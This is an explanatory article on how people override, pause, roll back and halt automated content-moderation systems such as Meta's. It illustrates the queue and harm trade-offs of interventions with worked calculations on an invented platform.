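# Human Override and Emergency Interruption of Automated Content Systems

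## What an automated content system does and what interrupting it means

Automated moderation uses software to find posts or accounts that seem to break a platform's rules, and to act on them without a person deciding each case. Large social networks depend on it because people upload far more than staff could read. The Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews how Meta polices Facebook, Instagram and Threads, says in *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* that machines already make most moderation decisions.

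Interrupting such a system means that a named person changes what it does while it is running. They might reverse one decision, halt one function, or restore the software to an earlier state. The software works as a chain of steps, so what is worth stopping depends on which step has gone wrong. Much the same is true of software that writes and publishes content by itself, which platforms and publishers increasingly use.

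### One post through the pipeline

Suppose someone uploads a picture that shows the symptoms of breast cancer. Software first computes a fingerprint of the picture, a short code that stays nearly the same when somebody crops or recompresses the file. It then compares that code with a matching bank, a store of fingerprints of known material. If there is a match, the platform applies the action assigned to that entry, and nobody needs to look at the picture again. Banks are useful because one judgement applies to every later copy, but this also means that a wrong entry takes down innocent copies for as long as it stays in the bank. A missing entry does damage too. The Oversight Board found that Meta had not banked a sexual deepfake resembling an Indian public figure until the Board asked about it. Meta had banked a similar image of an American because of press reports, but the Indian case had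 no press coverage.

The breast cancer picture matches nothing, so it goes on to the classifiers. A classifier is a model that scores how likely content is to break a given rule, and a platform runs many of them, for rules on matters such as nudity, hate speech and fraud. The system acts by itself only when a score is above a confidence threshold. If the threshold for nudity were 0.95, for example, the system would immediately remove a picture that scored 0.97. A platform can also set a lower threshold, perhaps 0.60, and send everything between the two to human reviewers, while posts below the lower threshold stay up. Raising the upper threshold makes the system remove fewer innocent posts, but it also leaves more violating ones up or in the reviewers' queue. With an imperfect classifier, no setting eliminates both errors.

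Instagram's nudity classifier removed a picture of this kind, posted for a Brazilian awareness campaign, even though it had "Breast Cancer" written at the top in Portuguese. Acting against content or an account that broke no rule is wrongful enforcement, which engineers call a false positive. Meta improved its detection of such context in July 2021. The Oversight Board reports that over 30 days in early 2023, the improvements helped send to human review 2,500 pieces of content that the software would previously have removed on its own.

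Real systems are more complicated than a single score compared with a single threshold. Techdirt's *Kansas Reflector Mostly Admits That Meta’s Blocking Of Their Site Wasn’t Deliberate* explains that several signals that wouldn't matter alone can together trigger a block on a news site, and that the signals, weights and thresholds probably change all the time. Explaining such a block a week later requires knowing what the settings were on the day it happened. Providing that information is one use of an intervention record, the log entry that shows who changed what, when, why, on what authority and until when.

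Above the threshold, the system takes an action. Removal takes the post out of view, while demotion leaves it up but shows it to fewer people. A label gives viewers information about the post, such as that the image has been altered. The Oversight Board considers labels less intrusive than removal. Suspension applies to the whole account. Many platforms count each removal as a strike against the account, and enough strikes lead to posting restrictions or harsher penalties. The Board warns that because the software works so fast, violations can accumulate and disable an account. This may happen before the owner has read the first notice.

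That notice is the next step. The Board wants it to explain why the platform removed the content and whether a person or a machine made the decision. The user can then appeal, which means asking the platform to review the decision. Ideally, the appeal lets the user add context that the software missed.

Sources disagree about whether people review appeals at Meta. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), people make the final decision on appeals of disabled accounts. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes the case of Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. Meta flagged the accounts for deletion, alleging fraud and deception. Hanson appealed, and a week later an automated reply rejected the appeal and ruled out further review. More than 60,000 users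 have signed a petition that asks, among other things, for a human to review appeals. An override is a person's decision that replaces the system's decision in a single case, so an appeal decided only by software is not an override, even if it succeeds.

### Acting on the system itself

An override corrects one case but not the other posts that the same classifier will misjudge. To prevent those errors, someone has to intervene in the system itself. They can do this at several levels, from a single setting to the whole system.

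A pause, the mildest kind of halt, temporarily stops one automated function. A stop control, often called a kill switch, is the technical means by which a person halts a function at once. An automatic stop, or circuit breaker, is a rule that halts the function without waiting for a person when a measured signal, such as the number of removals per minute, crosses a limit. Posts keep arriving during a halt, and they can go up unchecked, wait in a queue, or go up with limited reach. The arrangement that applies to content and accounts during the halt is called the safe state, although each of these options harms somebody.

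In a staged release, software engineers apply a change to a small share of traffic and extend it to more only if the measurements stay normal. A rollback returns software, settings or a model to an earlier version. The incident lead is the one person with authority over the response during an emergency.

### Two kinds of emergency

One kind of emergency is a fault, in which the system is wrong and must stop. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) record a small example from the last quarter of 2025, when a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for a very brief period. A more public example came in October 2026, when Meta suspended the Instagram account of the protest coalition No Kings during a national day of action and later blamed its automated systems (Wallace, 2026, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*). The response to a fault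 is to halt the function, go back to a version that worked, and undo the wrongful decisions.

In a crisis, by contrast, the software may be working as its engineers intended, but circumstances have changed. On 8 January 2023, supporters of the former president Jair Bolsonaro stormed Brazil's Congress, Supreme Court and presidential palace. Estadão's *‘STF do Facebook’ afirma que empresa errou ao não tirar do ar* reports that Meta announced it would remove content supporting or praising the attack, said it had designated Brazil a temporary high-risk location, and took down calls to storm federal buildings. Such crisis measures are temporary changes to moderation or ranking, made because events outside the platform have raised the risk. Rolling back to an earlier version would not help, because that version was built for the conditions before the crisis, so someone has to change the system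 temporarily and remember to reverse the change afterwards.

The Brazilian case also shows that sending posts to human reviewers does not by itself ensure that harmful ones are removed. Five days before the attack, a user posted a video calling on Brazilians to besiege Congress. Users reported it seven times within two days. Human reviewers examined the reports and one appeal, and found no violation each time. Meta removed the video on 20 January, after the Oversight Board had taken up the case.

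Both faults and crises can lead a system to remove too much content or too little. The National's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026) quotes an Oversight Board statement that Meta's failures in elections and tense periods often include both "overenforcement that suppresses political speech and underenforcement that undermines electoral integrity". A bug can make a classifier miss violations or flag innocent posts. A crisis can call for looser rules on some content, such as graphic footage that witnesses post as evidence, and stricter rules on other content. The two emergencies differ in where the cause lies. An incident lead who misjudges the cause could switch off classifiers during a riot, while people are organising violence, or tighten thresholds on a model that is already removing innocent posts because of a bug.

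For both emergencies, preventive mechanisms limit harm before an error or a crisis has spread, and reactive mechanisms stop and repair harm after somebody has noticed it.

### How far automation has gone

For a long time, posts that a classifier could not judge confidently went to human reviewers. Meta, whose shift away from this practice is the best documented, is now giving many of these posts to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It started with the easy cases. In May 2025 the public radio station WYSU (2025) reported that Meta was using such models to clear posts that it was "highly confident" broke no rule, which left reviewers more time for the rest. On 19 March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI systems for enforcement "over the next few years". The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026) quotes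 the company as saying it would rely less on outside vendors.

The shift has been faster than "the next few years" might suggest. By June 2026, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests, and Meta aimed to automate 90% or more in some violation categories by the end of the year, according to Financial Times reporting that Wallace cites. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* draws on the same reporting and dates the halfway mark to 2025. The figure covers only requests for human review, so language models took over about half of the work that had been left to people, in addition to what banks and classifiers already handled.

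Meta justifies this on grounds of quality, reporting that in its tests the language models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations. According to the March account of the new systems, they cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the older ones covered about 80 languages. For adult sexual solicitation, they caught more than twice as much violating content as people did and cut mistakes by over 60%. Meta also says it moves to AI-first enforcement only after a system has beaten the existing one in all its tests, and that it continuously evaluates every model in use.

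Some employees, however, told the Financial Times that the rollout was too fast and had too little oversight. They said the models still remove harmless posts or quietly hide them. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports that they also complained about a lack of adequate measures of how well the models perform. Meta rejects the criticism. According to the same report, Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and then told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Such a switch can alter decisions under many rules on the same day. Engineers use staged releases and keep a rollback ready for this situation.

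There is still little public evidence of harm from the new models specifically. The OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, classed the June news as a hazard because the coverage described no actual harm. Constantin reports that when the New York Times later asked Meta about five banned accounts, a spokesman said older tools had banned all five.

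But suppose Meta is right about the averages. If human reviewers get 3 decisions in 100 wrong, 13% fewer errors means about 2.6 in 100, which is a real gain but leaves most of the errors in place. Averages also don't show whether errors are scattered or repeated. A few hundred tired or careless reviewers mostly make different mistakes on different posts, while a fault in a model that handles every post repeats the same mistake on every similar post until somebody stops it. Meta's bug of late 2025 fits this pattern, since the company described its error rate for the quarter as consistent apart from that one brief surge. So a model can make fewer errors than people on average and still need a stop control, perhaps more than they did. The employees' complaint about measurement matters here because nobody can stop a fault that the measurements don't show.

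### An invented platform for the calculations

Companies publish too little about their queues and staffing for anyone to calculate how an emergency would unfold on a real platform. The calculations from here on use an invented platform, with round figures to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Each day on the invented platform | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts | 10,000,000 |
| Automated removals | 100,000 |
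| Wrongful removals among them (3%) | 3,000 |
| Reviewers' decisions (120 people, 250 each) | 30,000 |
| of which borderline posts that the software sends to people | 20,000 |
| of which checks on samples of automated removals | 4,800 |
| of which appeals, user reports and everything else | 5,200 |

The error rate depends heavily on whether it is calculated as a share of removals or of all posts. Meta uses all posts, and reports that it incorrectly removed less than 0.1% of the content produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. On the invented platform, the 3,000 wrongful removals a day are 3% of removals but only 0.03% of posts. That would look excellent by Meta's measure, even though the platform would be wrongly removing about two posts a minute.

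The reviewers' sample covers 4.8% of automated removals, so on a normal day they should find about 144 of the 3,000 errors. Most of the others are found only if the user appeals, and reviewers have little capacity for appeals. Even if they used all of their remaining 5,200 decisions on appeals, the queue would start to grow once users appealed more than about one removal in twenty.

The staff also cannot take over if somebody halts the software. At 250 decisions a day each, checking the 100,000 posts that the software now removes every day would take 400 reviewers, and the platform has 120. Even 400 would be enough only if something had already picked out those posts, because reading all ten million would take 40,000 people.

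## Deciding what people can change while the system runs

The hypothetical platform's staff cannot do the software's work themselves, so anyone who wants to correct the software usually needs a smaller change than switching it off. Engineers have to decide in advance which smaller changes people can make, because there is no time to build a new control during an emergency.

### Interventions that come to an end

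In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Thomas Herrmann (2026) describes an intervention as a temporary change to what an automated system does, after which the system carries on as before. People can see that it has resumed, so nobody has to remember to switch it back on. For example, a driver might stop a self-parking car while small children walk past, and the car then finishes parking.

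Herrmann calls a temporary change an intervention and a lasting one a reconfiguration. Turning a knob on an office coffee machine is an intervention if it adds water to one cup and the next person finds the usual settings, but a reconfiguration if it changes every later cup. On a platform, if someone leaves a threshold at an unusual value, a colleague on the night shift might misread the removal figures. Frequent interventions of the same kind are a sign that the system needs reconfiguring. For example, if reviewers have to restore breast cancer pictures every October, engineers should improve the nudity classifier.

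An emergency stop alone is not enough. Herrmann's example is the brake assistant in lorries, which is meant to prevent rear-end collisions. It may brake needlessly when a car joins the motorway close in front, so some drivers switch it off. Occasionally they forget to switch it on again and are back at risk of a serious crash. Herrmann would give drivers a button that interrupts the assistant for a preset time and signals when it is active again.

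The other problem is that people avoid using an emergency stop because it interrupts everything and restarting takes time. They let a malfunctioning process run or find a way around it. Moderators who had only a master switch would be in the same position. If a spam rule began removing posts by a few hundred charities, hardly anyone would halt the detection of terrorist videos to save those posts. A team might quietly approve every charity's appeal instead, which would leave the bad rule running.

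Resuming on a timer, though, only suits temporary situations, like the children behind the car. A broken classifier is still broken when the time runs out. Herrmann's definition also lets an event end an intervention, which is better for a fault. The halt should last until an engineer has confirmed the repair, and the timer should only alert someone that the function is still off.

### Six levels of intervention

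Herrmann sorts interventions into six levels by how much planning they require. Each level has one version for continuous control, such as driving, and another for decisions about separate cases, such as warehouse orders. Moderation resembles both. Each removal is a decision about one post, but the invented platform removes more than one post a second, so people often have to act on the whole stream of removals.

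At level 1, a person rejects a decision or interrupts a process, and chooses when the automation resumes. A warehouse employee might delay one order until a storm passes. Similarly, a moderator could pause the removal of a newspaper article until the editor answers a question about it.

At level 2, a person takes over or modifies the result. In Herrmann's example, a driver steers by hand until the car has passed a construction site. On a platform, a moderator might put a warning label on a war photograph that the software wanted to remove, or a team might judge every post under one hashtag for an afternoon.

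At level 3, the person changes the data, thresholds or rules behind the decision. For example, somebody could raise the nudity threshold from 0.95 to 0.98 for the week of a breast cancer campaign. This requires more foresight, because it affects posts nobody has seen yet.

Level 4 is exploration, where the person makes a change to find out what it does. Herrmann describes a plant operator who receives a warning that a pump needs replacing. The operator might keep a spare pump ready and ignore the warning to see whether it was right. Or they might raise the alarm threshold and check whether the alarm would still have caught past failures.

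Checking old cases suits moderation much better, since ignoring live warnings would be an experiment on the public. Reviewers on the invented platform check 4,800 automated removals a day and find about 144 wrongful ones. Suppose 60 of those 144 scored below 0.98, and so did 480 of the 4,656 correct removals. Since the sample is 4.8% of all removals, staff can calculate, without changing a live setting, that a threshold of 0.98 would spare about 1,250 innocent posts a day across the platform. It would also stop the automatic removal of about 10,000 violating posts a day.

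Level 5 covers rules for future cases. On a Friday, for instance, someone might set a rule that reviewers decide all cases about polling places during Sunday's election. Planning is harder at this level because feedback comes late. A mistake in the rule may not show until Sunday, when voters are already reading the posts.

Level 6 involves several processes that depend on one another. In Herrmann's example, an order waits for a court ruling even though other deliveries depend on it. On a platform, someone who pauses removals under a faulty rule also has to decide what to do about the strikes the rule has already produced. Otherwise the platform may keep suspending accounts because of a rule it has switched off.

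Herrmann derived the levels from a theory of how people plan their actions and did not test them experimentally. According to the same chapter, nobody has yet built a complete interface of this kind, and laboratory studies are difficult because interventions respond to rare problems that researchers cannot reproduce at will. The levels are a useful checklist for designers, but there is no evidence yet that a platform offering all six would handle emergencies better.

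They also work poorly as a list of options for the person in charge, because the effort an intervention takes is a poor guide to its consequences. Halting all enforcement is a level 1 act that requires one press and one decision about when to resume, but on the invented platform it affects ten million posts a day.

### A menu ordered by scope

A more practical menu starts with the change that affects the fewest posts.

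| Intervention | Main cost | When it is the right choice |
|---|---|---|
| Override one decision | One reviewer's time; similar errors continue | The mistake depends on something peculiar to the post |
| Raise a threshold | More violating posts stay up or go to reviewers | The errors cluster just above the old threshold |
| Downgrade removal to a hold | Innocent posts wait; the review queue grows | Staff suspect a fault but have not confirmed it |
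| Disable one rule | Nothing enforces that rule automatically | The fault lies in one classifier or one set of instructions |
| Pause one language or region | People there lose the protection of every paused rule | The system misreads one language, or events in one place have changed what posts mean |
| Halt all enforcement | The whole platform loses automated protection | The fault affects a shared component, or nobody can locate it |

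A single override takes little work, but overrides don't scale. Even if users appealed only the 3,000 wrongful removals on a normal day, reviewing those appeals would use more than half of the 5,200 decisions that staff can still make after their routine work.

A higher threshold can also be more expensive than it looks. In the example above, the change from 0.95 to 0.98 moves 11,250 posts a day into the range that goes to reviewers, more than twice what they have time for. And it does nothing about a fault that gives innocent posts a score of 0.99. (Platforms also move thresholds in wartime, when the classifier may be working normally.)

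The limit on a language pause depends on how many reviewers can read the language. The 5,200 decisions correspond to 5.2% of automated removals, so in principle the platform could indefinitely pause a language with a 5% share of removals. But if only six reviewers read that language, they can make 1,500 decisions a day even if they drop all their other work, which lowers the limit to 1.5%.

The best intervention is the smallest one that contains the whole fault, but it is hard to identify in the first few minutes. Staff who are unsure can start by holding a fairly wide range of posts and narrow the hold as they learn more, since they can later release or remove any held post. Herrmann also wants the interface to distinguish between sensing, deciding and acting. In moderation, these correspond roughly to the classifier's score, the threshold and the removal. A hold changes only the action,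 so the classifiers keep scoring posts and engineers can see whether a repair is working.

### Handing control over and giving it back

Each intervention on the menu transfers some control from the software to a person, who must later return it. *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200, 2024) provides a vocabulary for these transfers. This technical specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC applies to AI systems in general.

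ISO sets two conditions for controllability. The system has to show its state to the controller, and it has to accept and carry out instructions that change that state. A platform whose staff see removal figures only once a week fails the first condition, even if its stop button works. In ISO's terms, a control point is a place where someone can apply a control, such as a switch, and a span of control is the set of control points that serve one purpose. To pause enforcement in Portuguese, for example, the incident lead might need to use the control points for removals, strikes and the matching bank together.

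A transfer of control consists of engagement, in which the controller takes over a set of control points, and disengagement, in which the controller releases them. Engagement sometimes includes a confirmation that the controller now has the control points. ISO stresses that the transfer does not itself apply any control. An incident lead who has taken charge of the removal function has therefore not yet stopped any removals, and the interface should make this obvious.

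ISO's introduction adds that a transfer should ideally be reasonably quick and simple and interrupt both sides as little as possible. The original proposal, on which the British standards body BSI invited comments, was a little firmer and said that a transfer should be easy. Both documents warn that either side may be uncertain during the handover. On a platform, one shift might think the next has taken over a paused rule, while the next thinks the software is enforcing it again.

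Some work will be half finished when control changes hands. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) separates interrupting an agent from taking over its task, and raises the question of whether the agent should abort at once, finish its current step or undo recent ones. In content moderation, the answer depends on the step. The system should abort removals that it has decided on but not yet carried out. If it has already removed a post, it should still notify the user, who otherwise won't know that there is anything to appeal.

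ISO also warns that some side effects are irreversible. For example, a platform can restore a post about a demonstration the day after it took place, but most of the people who would have gone will see the post too late.

### What happens to posts during a halt

ISO defines a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control, and it counts uncertain states as unsafe. No arrangement for a halt on a social network would meet that standard, but designers can choose the least harmful one for each kind of content before they need it.

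The simplest arrangements are to publish everything, block everything, or hold suspicious posts for review. In one hour the invented platform receives about 417,000 posts, of which its software would normally remove about 4,170. If the platform publishes everything, about 4,040 violating posts go up, along with about 125 that the software would have wrongly removed. If it blocks everything, it also blocks more than 412,000 posts that the software would have left alone. A hold affects only the 4,170, but it works only while the classifiers are running. If they are off, the hold has to cover all 417,000 posts.

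For spam, it is best to hold posts until the classifier is working again. A single spam post does little harm, but spammers post in bulk and can exploit a gap in filtering, so publishing everything does more harm the longer the halt lasts. Delaying most legitimate advertisements by a few hours does little harm. Once engineers have repaired the classifier, it can rescore the queue and release those advertisements, so a hold needs almost no reviewers.

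A platform should keep blocking known child sexual abuse material automatically when it halts everything else. Publishing all uploads would let this material through, and every further viewing harms the child. Holding uploads for review would make staff look at the images. Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material* explains that software can block uploads that match known material without anyone having to view them. If staff suspect that an entry in the matching database is wrong, the platform can keep blocking copies of that file while a specialist checks it, with no penalty for the uploader's account in the meantime.

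A button that halted all enforcement could also put a platform in breach of the law. According to CNA's *UK regulator orders tougher action on child abuse material*, the British regulator Ofcom will require platforms to expand the technology that detects and removes known abuse images, and expects the duties to take effect from early 2027 if Parliament approves. Ofcom is already checking whether services use matching against illegal intimate images, and has opened two investigations into companies it suspects of failing to do so. It has also proposed that platforms remove such images within 48 hours of a report.

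Political speech needs the opposite default. A call to join a demonstration this afternoon is useless tomorrow, so a long hold amounts to removal. In July 2026 Ofcom consulted on duties that would require the largest services to notify recognised news publishers and let them respond before acting against their content, with limited exceptions. A blanket hold on news would fit badly with those duties. But publishing everything is also dangerous, as the calls to besiege Brazil's Congress showed. The technology news site DIGIT describes an intermediate option from Ofcom's earlier proposals, in which platforms would not recommend possibly illegal material until someone had reviewed it. If the post stays up, the author's followers can still find it. But withholding recommendations would be a hidden penalty for political posts that show no sign of illegality, so platforms should publish those as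 normal.

The defaults differ so much because the relative harm of the two possible mistakes depends on the type of content. Suppose that leaving up a violating post does *h* times as much harm as removing an innocent one. Publishing everything the software would remove then does less harm than letting it continue only if the share of wrongful removals is above *h*/(1 + *h*). Someone who thinks losing a legitimate political post is four times as bad as leaving up a violating one would set *h* at 0.25, and should publish once more than 20% of removals are wrongful. For child abuse material, *h* might be 1,000, which raises the threshold to 99.9%. These values are moral judgements and people will disagree about them, but no single default could suit both types of content.

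### How long a pause the staff can absorb

Holding posts for review takes up reviewers' time. If the invented platform pauses automated removals for one hour and holds the posts instead, about 4,170 extra posts go to its reviewers. The reviewers have spare capacity for about 5,200 decisions a day, or 217 an hour, so the queue clears in about 19 hours. If they review the oldest posts first, the average post waits about 9 hours and the last one about 18.

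That is tolerable by one public standard. In May 2026 Ofcom accepted X's commitment to review British reports of suspected illegal terrorist and hate content within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours. If the invented platform applied the same targets to its held posts, it could pause for about two and a half hours before the average wait exceeded 24 hours.

During a full pause, however, 100,000 posts join the queue each day and only 5,200 leave it, so the backlog grows by about 95,000 a day. Clearing one day's backlog would take another 18 days. Reassigning reviewers barely helps. Even if all 120 worked only on held posts, the backlog would still grow by 70,000 a day, and the 20,000 borderline posts they normally judge would pile up elsewhere.

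In practice the delays would probably be longer, because reviewers normally use the 5,200 spare decisions for appeals and user reports, and a fault that removes innocent posts produces more appeals. Staffing also varies over the day. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, criticise the usual mathematical models for assuming that software can pass a case to a person at a fixed cost and get an answer immediately. Their model includes congestion, which delays reviews. The classifiers learn from those reviews, so a long queue also delays the information that would improve them.

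An incident lead who knows that a one-day halt means nearly three weeks of backlog will hesitate to order it, and will order it too late or not at all, much as people avoid Herrmann's emergency stop and let the process run. The platform is unlikely to go from 120 reviewers to 400 for rare emergencies, so it has to make its halts smaller and send fewer of the held posts to people. In Lykouris and Weng's model, software selects which posts go to human review, and a platform can do something similar during a halt. Reviewers could take political posts and possible threats first, while spam waits for the repaired classifier. If that classifier could settle 90% of the 94,800 posts left after a one-day halt, the reviewers would finish the rest in under two days.

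## Preventing harm or reacting to it: how the two designs differ

Because a halt quickly fills the review queue, platforms benefit greatly from stopping errors before they spread far enough to require one. Some errors will still get through, so most platforms need both preventive and reactive mechanisms. Engineers rarely have time to build everything, and it helps to know the benefits and drawbacks of each design.

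Either design can act on the platform's own software or on users' posts. Blocking an upload restrains a person and can silence them. People also call it "prevention" when a platform tries a new classifier on a small share of traffic, but that restrains only the software and can't silence anyone.

### The two designs side by side

| | Preventive mechanism | Reactive mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A routine step, such as an upload or a software update | A sign of harm, such as an alarm, a surge of appeals or a journalist's call |
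| What staff must know beforehand | Which errors to expect and what normal figures look like | Who can stop which function, but not the cause |
| Who decides | Engineers and policy staff, in advance | A reviewer or the incident lead, with the case in front of them |
| How fast it acts | Before publication or within seconds | After hours, days or weeks |
| What a false alarm costs | A short delay, but for many people and every day | An unnecessary halt, which is rare but expensive |
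| What a miss costs | The harm spreads until a reactive mechanism catches it | The harm continues until somebody outside complains loudly enough |
| How it ends | By itself, when the post or update passes the check | When a person ends it and repairs the damage |
| What evidence it leaves | A log of checks, but no trace of the harm it averted | Real cases, with known victims and times |

A preventive mechanism covers only the faults its designers foresaw, whereas a reactive one can deal with unforeseen faults if someone notices the harm and can find the right control.

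Prevention is also harder to evaluate. A log can record that a filter blocked 500 uploads, but not how far they would have spread. Even a very large record of completed actions can be hard to interpret. Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When Transparency Falls Short*, examined 1.58 billion moderation actions that eight platforms reported to an EU database over eight months around the European Parliament elections of June 2024. They found no significant change in enforcement around the vote, but could not tell whether the platforms had changed nothing or the structure of the database had hidden the changes.

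A single system can combine the two designs. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated moderator based on control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots. The moderator compares the state of the platform with a target and plans several steps ahead, but it carries out only the first step before measuring the platform again and making a new plan. Planning ahead is preventive, and correcting the plan after each measurement is reactive. In the simulations, this approach used severe measures more selectively than the alternatives and recovered better after an outside event caused a surge of harmful posts. Somebody still has to choose the target, and real users may not respond as the simulated ones did.

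### What each hour of delay costs

The damage from a fault depends on how fast it produces errors and how long it runs:

excess wrongful decisions = excess errors per hour × (time to notice + time to decide + time for the stop to take effect)

The invented platform's software removes about 4,170 posts an hour, about 125 of them (3%) wrongly. Suppose a faulty update raises the share to 30% while the number of removals stays the same. The software then makes 1,250 wrongful removals an hour, 1,125 more than normal. If staff need 48 hours to notice the fault, 2 hours to decide what to do and half an hour to put the stop into effect, the fault lasts 50.5 hours and causes about 56,800 extra wrongful removals.

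| Case | Notice | Decide | Take effect | Extra wrongful removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 48 h | 2 h | 30 min | 56,800 |
| Instant stop | 48 h | 2 h | 0 | 56,300 |
| Decision in half the time | 48 h | 1 h | 30 min | 55,700 |
| Fault noticed in 4 hours | 4 h | 2 h | 30 min | 7,300 |
| Fault noticed in 10 minutes | 10 min | 2 h | 30 min | 3,000 |
| Update on 5% of traffic first | 48 h | 2 h | 30 min | 2,840 |

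In the starting case, noticing the problem accounts for 95% of the total delay, so a perfect stop button would prevent only about 560 posts. But when staff notice within ten minutes, the two hours of deciding make up three quarters of the delay, and it becomes worth arguing about who may press the button without asking first.

Forty-eight hours is also slow given what the staff already know. Reviewers on the invented platform check about 200 automated removals an hour. Normally about six of those 200 are wrongful, but during the fault about sixty would be. Reviewers would see the increase within the first hour, so a two-day delay would mean that nobody was keeping count of wrongful removals.

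Staged release reduces the other factor in the formula, the number of errors per hour. It helps even if nobody notices the fault any sooner, because a fault confined to 5% of traffic would have to run for about six weeks to affect as many posts as in the starting case. Staff have to measure the small group separately, because the error share across the whole platform would rise only from 3% to 4.35%, which is easy to overlook.

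Staged release also delays good updates. Suppose a typical good update cuts the error share from 3% to 2.5%, sparing 500 innocent posts a day. Holding it back from 95% of traffic for two days leads to about 950 avoidable wrongful removals. A bad update released to all traffic at once causes about 54,000 more wrongful removals than one that starts at 5% of traffic. On these figures, staged release reduces wrongful removals overall if more than about one update in 58 is that bad. An urgent repair to a classifier that is already misfiring may well deserve an exception.

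### Harmful posts that stay up

A fault can also make the software miss violating posts, and the same formula gives their number. The invented platform correctly removes about 4,040 posts an hour. If a fault let a quarter of those posts through for the same 50.5 hours, about 51,000 violating posts would stay up.

A count of posts is a poor measure of this kind of harm because it doesn't include timing. A wrongful removal keeps hurting the author until somebody restores the post, but a harmful post does most of its damage early, while people are still seeing and sharing it. Removing it on the third day may achieve very little.

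*The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* (Schneider and Rizoiu, 2023) models how much harm can still be prevented by removing a post late. It treats a harmful post much like a case of an infectious disease, because the post provokes further harmful posts, which provoke more. The model uses a post's potential harm, *n*, which is the average number of further harmful posts it directly provokes, and its half-life, which is the time it takes to provoke half of them.

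Since *n* is below 1, every chain eventually dies out. If nobody intervenes, a chain contains 1/(1 − *n*) posts on average, including the original. Removal at time *D* reduces the number of direct successors from *n* to *a*:

*a* = *n* × (1 − (*c* / (*c* + *D*))^*θ*)

share of harm avoided = (*n* − *a*) / (1 − *a*)

Here *c* is a short waiting time before users react, which Schneider and Rizoiu set at 30 seconds. The exponent *θ* describes how quickly interest fades. It is calculated from the half-life, which equals *c* × (2^(1/*θ*) − 1).

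They fitted the model to Twitter posts from the second half of 2022. For posts with the hashtag #climatescam, the typical values were *n* = 0.75 and a half-life of 7.48 minutes, which gives a *θ* of about 0.25. After 24 hours, (30/86,430)^0.25 is about 0.14, so 14% of the direct successors are still to come and *a* is about 0.65. Removal at that point shortens the average chain from 4 posts to about 2.8 and avoids 29% of the harm. Removal after one hour would avoid about 47%.

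Removal after nearly 200 half-lives can still give a 29% reduction, partly because interest fades slowly after the initial burst. The figure also depends on the assumption that the platform removes every harmful successor when it reaches the same age. If the platform removed only the original post after 24 hours, the model would give a reduction of just 10%. Finding the successors therefore matters more than the 29% figure suggests.

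Late removal also prevents more harm when a post is more viral, because each prevented successor would have had successors of its own. For #americafirst, where *n* was only 0.44, removal after 24 hours avoided 13% of the harm, and the platform would have had to act within 2.2 hours to avoid 20%. Schneider and Rizoiu conclude that people who flag content should focus on the posts with the highest potential harm.

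The half-life also varies widely between platforms. The cited estimates, from 2023, range from 24 minutes on Twitter and 105 minutes on Facebook to 20 hours on Instagram and 8.8 days on YouTube. A reviewer who takes a day therefore acts after most of a tweet's audience has seen it, but before most of a YouTube video's audience has.

### What happened when platforms removed posts late

In *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023) followed Facebook posts by 2,551 American news sources around the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. They found that 90% of engagement, counted as likes, comments and shares, came within 30 hours of posting. Posts that disappeared in the weeks before the attack had been up for a median of 21 hours, and their removal prevented only 21.2% of the engagement the researchers predicted for them.

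Facebook announced two policy changes during the crisis, but six days passed before the researchers saw a meaningful change in removals. On 12 January Facebook began taking down older posts, but those 1,416 removals prevented less than 1% of predicted engagement.

These figures are out of date, and they leave out the posts Facebook stopped fastest. The researchers checked posts once a day, so they could miss posts that disappeared within hours, and they could not see anything Facebook had blocked before publication. They also did not know whether Facebook or the author had deleted a post.

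A newer study that checked posts more often found much the same. Edelson, Kovba and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation*, estimated that removals prevented 24–30% of predicted engagement. They followed 2.6 million posts in English, Ukrainian and Russian in the summer of 2023, checking every two or six hours, according to Northeastern University's *Facebook’s content moderation ‘happens too late,’ says new Northeastern research* (2025). A typical post collected half of its engagement within three hours. Laura Edelson, who led the work, blames the mismatch between a fast feed and slow moderation. If she is right, a platform could also narrow the gap by slowing the feed, which Goldstein and colleagues recommend investigating.

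Engagement was also very unequal, with 1% of the English posts attracting 58% of it. A platform with too few reviewers could therefore cover most of the engagement by reviewing a small share of posts. Suppose the 100,000 posts in the invented platform's one-day backlog followed the same pattern, and software could pick out the top 1%. Reviewers with capacity for 217 extra decisions an hour could judge those 1,000 posts in about five hours. But predicting which posts belong in the top 1% is hard, because a post that the platform has held from the start has no early engagement to go by.

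Some more recent evidence suggests that posts disappear late. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) found that between 32.5% and 42% of the posts that later became unavailable had already passed 100,000 plays. But the cause of each deletion is unknown, and some users probably deleted their own posts.

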